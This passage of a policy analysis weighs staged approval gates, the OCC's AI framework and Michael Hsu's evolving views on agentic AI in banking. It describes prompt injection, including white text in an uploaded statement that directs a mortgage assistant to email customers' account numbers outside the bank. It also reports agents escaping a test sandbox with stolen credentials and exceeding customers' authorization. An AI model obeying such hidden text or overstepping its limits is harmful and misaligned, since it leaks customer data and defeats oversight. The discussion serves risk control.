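| If controls aren't ready | The bank pauses | No required pause, though riskier uses may warrant less autonomy |
| Accountability | Clear before the gate opens, and shared with the supplier | The bank may name executives and owners |
| Stopping a running system | No circuit breakers | The bank may plan and test suspension |

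The OCC's framework and Hsu's stages have a good deal in common. Hsu would also have ranked the OCC's payment agent above its drafting model, since the agent acts and the model only assists. They differ when a system has little autonomy but a large effect. Hsu's stages put an agent that files internal documents above a co-pilot that helps staff turn down mortgages, and only his qualification about proportionate controls corrects the ranking. The OCC's framework is better on this point because it starts from the consequences, so it would probably rank the mortgage co-pilot higher without needing a qualification.

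The framework's rule about material changes is also better suited to software that suppliers keep updating. A new version of a model can behave quite differently without moving the bank to another stage, in which case none of Hsu's gates would apply. The framework says the bank may reassess the system whenever a change is material. But the bank has to recognize that a change is material, and small changes can add up to a material one. If the bank raises the amount an agent can pay out by 10 percent a month, the limit more than triples in a year without any single increase looking important. Hsu's gates wouldn't apply here either, since the system is already at the Agent stage.

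The largest difference from Hsu's gates is that the framework doesn't commit a bank to pause anywhere, though it gives an examiner grounds to ask who approved an agent and on what evidence. A lifecycle gate could serve as one of Hsu's gates if the bank put it at the point where a system gains the power to act, and if someone there could really refuse. But a bank could also put its gates at purchase, installation and retirement, and hand more decisions to the system between those points.

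The OCC's use of the word "gates" is no evidence that it borrowed the idea from Hsu. The OCC may well have meant the ordinary way banks approve new products, which is how Hsu himself used the word in 2023.

### Should any of this be binding?

Participants at the Treasury roundtable thought regulation should be principles-based, technology-neutral and flexible, and that supervision should fit the risks of each use. The U.S. Treasury named no speakers, so readers cannot tell how many banks held this view or how strongly. The OCC's framework is very close to what they wanted. Participants also said that customers were rapidly adopting agents for shopping and that financial firms had to be ready for them "to remain competitive". This gives some support, perhaps unintended, to Hsu's premise that competitive pressure would lead banks to put off controls.

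A coalition of 26 state and territorial attorneys general asked for much more: federal oversight of safety testing, public findings after incidents, and leaders who could make safety decisions without pressure to maximize profit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). In a letter to congressional leaders dated 23 September 2026, they warned that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system", as Connecticut Daily Intel (2026) reported in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*. Their main evidence came from AI companies, including a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

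Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted the letter with the banking agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance. The contrast is fair, but the attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI developers, and such a law might not require banks to do anything. It could help with another part of Hsu's proposal, that suppliers share responsibility for what their systems do in banks. An OCC examiner's guide can't impose that responsibility on suppliers.

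Others think examiners can manage with the powers they have. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners already had some tools for ensuring these systems operate safely, even though the federal guidance stopped short of rules. There is evidence for this. Schroeder reported that US regulators were already asking banks what limits they placed on advanced AI and how they monitored it before the framework came out. According to the American Banker column, examiners would probably keep asking about generative and agentic AI on general grounds of safety and soundness, regardless of what the April guidance excluded.

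The OCC didn't need a new law from Congress to make banks wait for their supervisors' written non-objection before taking up crypto activities. It could presumably do the same for AI agents that move customers' money, but it could also drop that requirement as easily as it dropped the one for crypto.

The best argument against binding rules is that regulators would write the wrong ones. The history of electronic trading suggests that they often learn which controls are needed only after something goes wrong, and the OCC calls its framework a "living document" because it expects the technology and the risks to change. The best argument for binding rules is that a bank that pauses can lose customers to competitors that don't, and a voluntary framework does little to prevent this.

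A rule could deal with the competition problem without setting the tests in advance. Regulators could require every bank to stop and get approval before an AI agent gains the power to move customers' money, and leave the tests for approval to guidance that they revise every year as the technology changes. Every bank would then face the same pause. Banks would still complain about the delay, and examiners would need enough expertise to judge a test by its quality rather than its length.

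## Do gates suit today's AI agents, and does Hsu still stress caution?

In 2024 Hsu warned that banks might adopt AI faster than they could control it, but by April 2026 he thought they were in more danger of moving too slowly. He still wants strong controls, but he now puts most of them inside the agent, where they work all the time, and says little about pausing between stages. Gates can still suit the agents a bank runs, provided the bank looks at what each one has permission to do, but the bank can't apply them to agents run by customers or strangers.

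### Hsu's view since 2025

According to a biography for the 2026 OSFF London conference, Hsu is a venture partner at Core Innovation Capital, which invests in financial technology companies. The biography also lists him as a policy adviser to the payments company Stripe and to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It says he is a fellow at Cambridge Judge Business School and the Aspen Institute, and co-chairs a financial services group at ML Commons, a nonprofit that develops safety tests for AI. It gives no start dates. A similar biography from the National Fair Housing Alliance omits Stripe and Anthropic.

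Hsu's published view began to shift in an essay that the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) published that September. He repeated that banks had run into trouble when they became less cautious about derivatives and crypto. But he added that with digital banking, moving too slowly had proved riskier than moving too fast, and that AI was probably reaching the same turning point. "At some point, waiting will become imprudent," he wrote, and that point "may be now".

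Seven months later, Hsu no longer qualified the point with "may". Rob Blackwell asked him on the podcast Banking with Interest whether the bigger risk was that banks and regulators would move too fast on AI or too slowly. Hsu thought it was "much more the latter", according to the transcript in StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says* (2026).

His main reason was that skill with AI compounds. Someone who has learned to use a coding agent can build tools that do other jobs, so the gap between leaders and laggards widens. A bank that waits also keeps old systems, which can become more dangerous than new ones. These arguments are reasonable, but Hsu did not quantify the harm from delay, and digital banking is a convenient precedent because its outcome is already known.

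He included supervisors in the warning. Their budgets and staff are shrinking while the financial system gets faster, and he doesn't think they can learn what AI does by studying it or hiring consultants. Hsu, who isn't a programmer, described using Claude during a conference speech to sketch an agent that would pose as a customer on thousands of websites and look for scams. He also built a prototype that warns the writer of a new regulation when an older one already requires the same thing. Neither tool is proven, but an examiner who has never run an agent would find it hard to judge whether a bank had tested one well.

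### Is a gate the wrong kind of control?

When Hsu argued for speed, he also criticized model risk management. In 2025 he asked three banks how they controlled what was basically the same AI product. One treated it as a model, another as software and the third as a service from an outside vendor. Hsu said it is all three and a bank that picks one category will miss the risks of the other two. WatersTechnology's *Banks split over AI risk management* describes a similar dispute between banks that leave AI to their model specialists and banks that want senior leaders to oversee it.

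He called model risk management "a gatekeeping function" because a bank can't use a model until it passes. That works for a model that does one calculation, but an agent accepts any instruction a user can type, so nobody can test every case beforehand.

The criticism also applies to his own gates. If testers can't foresee what people will ask of an agent, they can't foresee it at the gate before the Agent stage. Hsu didn't mention the stages or gates in the interview, so he hasn't explained how the two ideas fit together. A gate can still work if it tests the limits around the agent. For example, a bank can't check every request a payment agent might receive, but it can check that the agent is unable to send more than $500, whatever the request.

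Hsu has done more to repair the accountability test. In 2024 he worried that a company with an opaque chatbot wouldn't know how to fix it. In his Open Banker article *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI*, he argued that a bank doesn't have to understand the inside of a model if it can find the step that failed and change it. He broke a money-laundering investigation into ten prompts, all written by compliance staff. One summarizes the transaction, another checks it against a list of warning signs, and later ones write the report and recommend whether to file it. If the recommendation is wrong, a reviewer can look for the prompt that produced the error.

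Hsu acknowledged that this has limits. A model's written reasoning may not match what it computed, and the records of several agents working together can be incomplete. A bank could test how much this matters at the gate by planting an error and seeing whether its staff can trace it.

### Approval fatigue

Hsu has also lost faith in having a person approve each action. When someone first uses a coding agent, it asks for permission, the user clicks yes, and ten seconds later it asks again. At that pace, a person would give 360 approvals an hour, which Hsu thinks provides only "the appearance of oversight". The analyst in the payment-screening example had the same problem at the Co-pilot stage.

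He prefers what he calls trust engineering, in which staff design a "harness" of controls on what information the agent can see, which tools it can use and when. He says, by comparison, that a handbrake can stop a horse and buggy, but an engine needs a different kind of brake. He described a visit by the software researcher Simon Willison to an online identity company where people neither write nor review the code. Agents check other agents at every step, around the clock. Willison came away thinking this could be stronger than human review if the company did it well.

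Hsu warned that so much checking is expensive. It may also catch fewer mistakes than expected when the checkers are similar. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and a checker catches 90. A second checker that catches 90 percent of the rest would leave one mistake, but a copy of the first checker may miss all ten.

### Reversal or addition?

Hsu has reversed his view of which danger is greater, but his practical advice has changed less. "You can't stand still. You can't sprint," he said in the podcast. A bank can follow that advice and keep its gates. It could let staff use an agent to draft internal reports this month, learn where the agent goes wrong, and still refuse to let it move money until the harness has passed its tests. Starting early also makes the later gate more useful, because the bank will know better what to test.

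Hsu also still expects an accident. He agreed with Willison's prediction of a disaster like the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers knew about a weak part but each safe launch made people more complacent. This resembles his 2024 account of risks building up until a reckoning. In PYMNTS's *Former OCC Director Michael Hsu Takes a Seat at the Venture Table*, an interview about his new job, he repeated his earlier point about better brakes and warned against a "pure race to the bottom".

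Hsu's original proposal left each bank to hold its gate alone while competitors moved ahead. He now wants banks to agree on common standards, which helps with this weakness. His model is what banks did after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998. They wrote detailed practices for measuring what trading partners might owe them, and regulators in effect adopted those practices. Hsu is helping ML Commons develop a shared test of how risky and reliable agents are in financial services, which every bank could use at its gate. But banks have less reason to agree now than they did after the 1998 crisis, when they expected heavy regulation if they did nothing.

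### From assistants to agents

Reliable figures on how many banks have moved from assistants to agents are hard to find. Orrick's *RegFi Episode 78* describes agentic AI as moving from theory into use in financial services but gives no count of firms or systems. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* mentions banks using generative AI to write emails, assess credit risk and predict which trades will fail to complete. Those uses could belong to the Input or Co-pilot stage, depending on who acts on the output. These sources don't show whether most banks have reached the Agent stage or only a few have.

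Counting would be difficult anyway, because one product can sit at any of the stages. In his 2025 essay Hsu quoted a prompt from Nathan Smith, a high school student who was testing whether ChatGPT could beat an index of small companies' shares. The prompt gives the AI "full control" over the size of its positions and the types of order. If a person reads the answer and decides whether to buy, the AI is at the Input stage. If the AI can log in to a brokerage account, the same words make it an agent. (Smith's $100 portfolio was up 26.9 percent after two months, against 4.8 percent for the index, but that is far too small a trial to show skill.)

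A bank can move from one stage to the next by connecting a tool, without buying or building anything new. A gate that depends on somebody proposing a new product could therefore miss the change.

### Hidden instructions

Hsu wants every bank executive and board member to understand prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI reads, such as a web page or an attached file. The AI may treat the hidden text as a command. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user tricks the AI directly.

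Prompt injection is especially dangerous when a system has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, a combination Willison named the "lethal trifecta." Hsu said that a system with only two of the three is fairly well protected.

Suppose a mortgage officer has an AI assistant that reads applications and drafts decisions. The officer makes every decision, so the bank has put the assistant at the Co-pilot stage. The assistant can open customer files, read documents that applicants upload, and email applicants to ask for a missing payslip. One applicant uploads a bank statement containing a line of white text on a white background, which the officer can't see. It tells the assistant to email 50 other customers' account numbers to an outside address. If the assistant follows that instruction, it sends the data before the officer has made any decision about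 the mortgage.

The bank could make the officer send the emails, which takes some time. It could instead let the assistant open only the applicant's file, so there is little worth stealing.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, though, and some agents can do harm without meeting all three of its conditions. If an agent reads untrusted invoices and can pay them, a hidden line in an invoice can redirect a payment even when the agent has no access to private data.

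At the gate, a bank should ask what the system can read, who else can write to that material, and what the system can send or change. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, suggests that banks also set the limits of delegation, weigh the consequences of errors and decide who can intervene. The bank should repeat these questions whenever someone adds a permission, even if the system is still called a co-pilot. In its November framework, the OCC already invites banks to treat an agent's permissions as something to defend. To make the gate work, a bank would have to build it into the software that grants access, because an employee can add a permission in a settings menu without thinking of it as a new stage.

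### Agents that banks don't run

No bank's gate would stop the AI agent in the nightmare scenario from Hsu's 2024 speech. The agent bets against banks and tries to start runs on them, after finding in market history that the worst crashes are associated with bank runs, that runs are associated with bad news about a bank, and that viral posts spread bad news easily. The scenario is a thought experiment, but Hsu called it "uncomfortably plausible", and none of the steps requires the agent's owner to want a bank run. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, makes a similar point about agents inside banks, which can create vulnerabilities by taking unexpected actions that serve the goal they were given.

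One reply is that Hsu proposed gates for AI that a bank uses as a tool, not for this. He told the story in the part of his speech about AI as a weapon, which he said needed "different responses". For cyberattacks, he pointed to banks' ability to keep operating through a disruption. For fraud, scams and ransomware, he suggested dividing responsibility among the companies involved, and mentioned the United Kingdom's practice of splitting the cost of refunds for some payment fraud. In 2026 he added that banks, other firms and regulators already have groups for jointly defending against cyberattacks, though everyone in them needs to learn more about AI.

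The reply is fair but incomplete. In Hsu's story, the owner uses the agent as a tool to make money, and it becomes a weapon on its own. None of the defenses he listed would clearly stop it. A broker could see the bets against the banks and a social media company could see the posts, but neither would see both.

The outside agents banks face in 2026 are more ordinary. Personal assistants such as Meta's Muse can pay bills and make reservations, and some customers give them access to their bank accounts. Barmann (2026), citing Axios and Reuters, reports in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* that agents have sometimes appeared to go beyond what customers authorized, for example by contacting customer service for them. Banks are rewriting their terms to keep agents out. Morgan Stanley has banned all third-party access to customer accounts, although a spokesperson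 said it had no evidence of rogue agents on its platforms. Charles Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of blocked agents and said "it's not many".

The economic incentive to use such agents is large. Muse and similar assistants could soon move household cash from checking accounts, which pay 0.1 percent on average, to accounts paying 3.3 to 5.0 percent, according to Apollo's *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?*. On $10,000, that would raise the interest earned from $10 a year to at least $330. The three largest US banks hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). Paying those rates on all of it would cost the banks $53 billion to $80 billion a year.

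That would hurt profits, but it wouldn't be a run. Beliūnas (2026) points out in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money* that most of the cash would stay in the banking system. A bank can also keep depositors by paying them more. In a run, depositors leave because they fear losing their money, and they all leave at once.

Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr also warned about this in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), a speech on 16 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), agents that watch for signs of trouble could move deposits so fast that a run develops in minutes. Barr also warned about traders relying on a few AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Households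 that all use the same assistant might well react alike too, which could make a run worse.

Experts consulted by American Banker thought a bank run driven by AI agents was possible but unlikely. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, gives technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as the reasons one won't happen soon. Inertia offers limited protection, because a customer has to overcome it only once, when setting up the agent. For now the number of users probably matters more. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in deposits and $15 billion in cash. If agents control 2 percent of the deposits and move all of it in an afternoon, the bank can cover the $2 billion from its cash. If they control 20 percent, it has to find another $5 billion before the day ends.

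Banks have some power over agents they don't run, because an agent needs an account to move money. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), published on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, proposes using financial access to govern AI agents, since a few large institutions can see and block transactions. This would put a gate at the account, where the bank decides what other people's agents may do. It works only if the bank can recognize an agent, and Barr said banks can't always verify an agent's identity or whether the customer gave it permission.

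Barr's remedies included explicit consent for specific actions and technical limits on what agents can do, according to the Chinese-language report *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (金融界, 2026). The consent checks could cause the approval fatigue Hsu describes. A customer whose assistant asks permission for every transfer will soon click yes without reading. Banks could ask only about unusual actions, such as a payment to a new recipient or a transfer of more than $1,000, and rely on fixed limits for the rest. Even then, thousands of frightened customers would approve transfers that empty their accounts.
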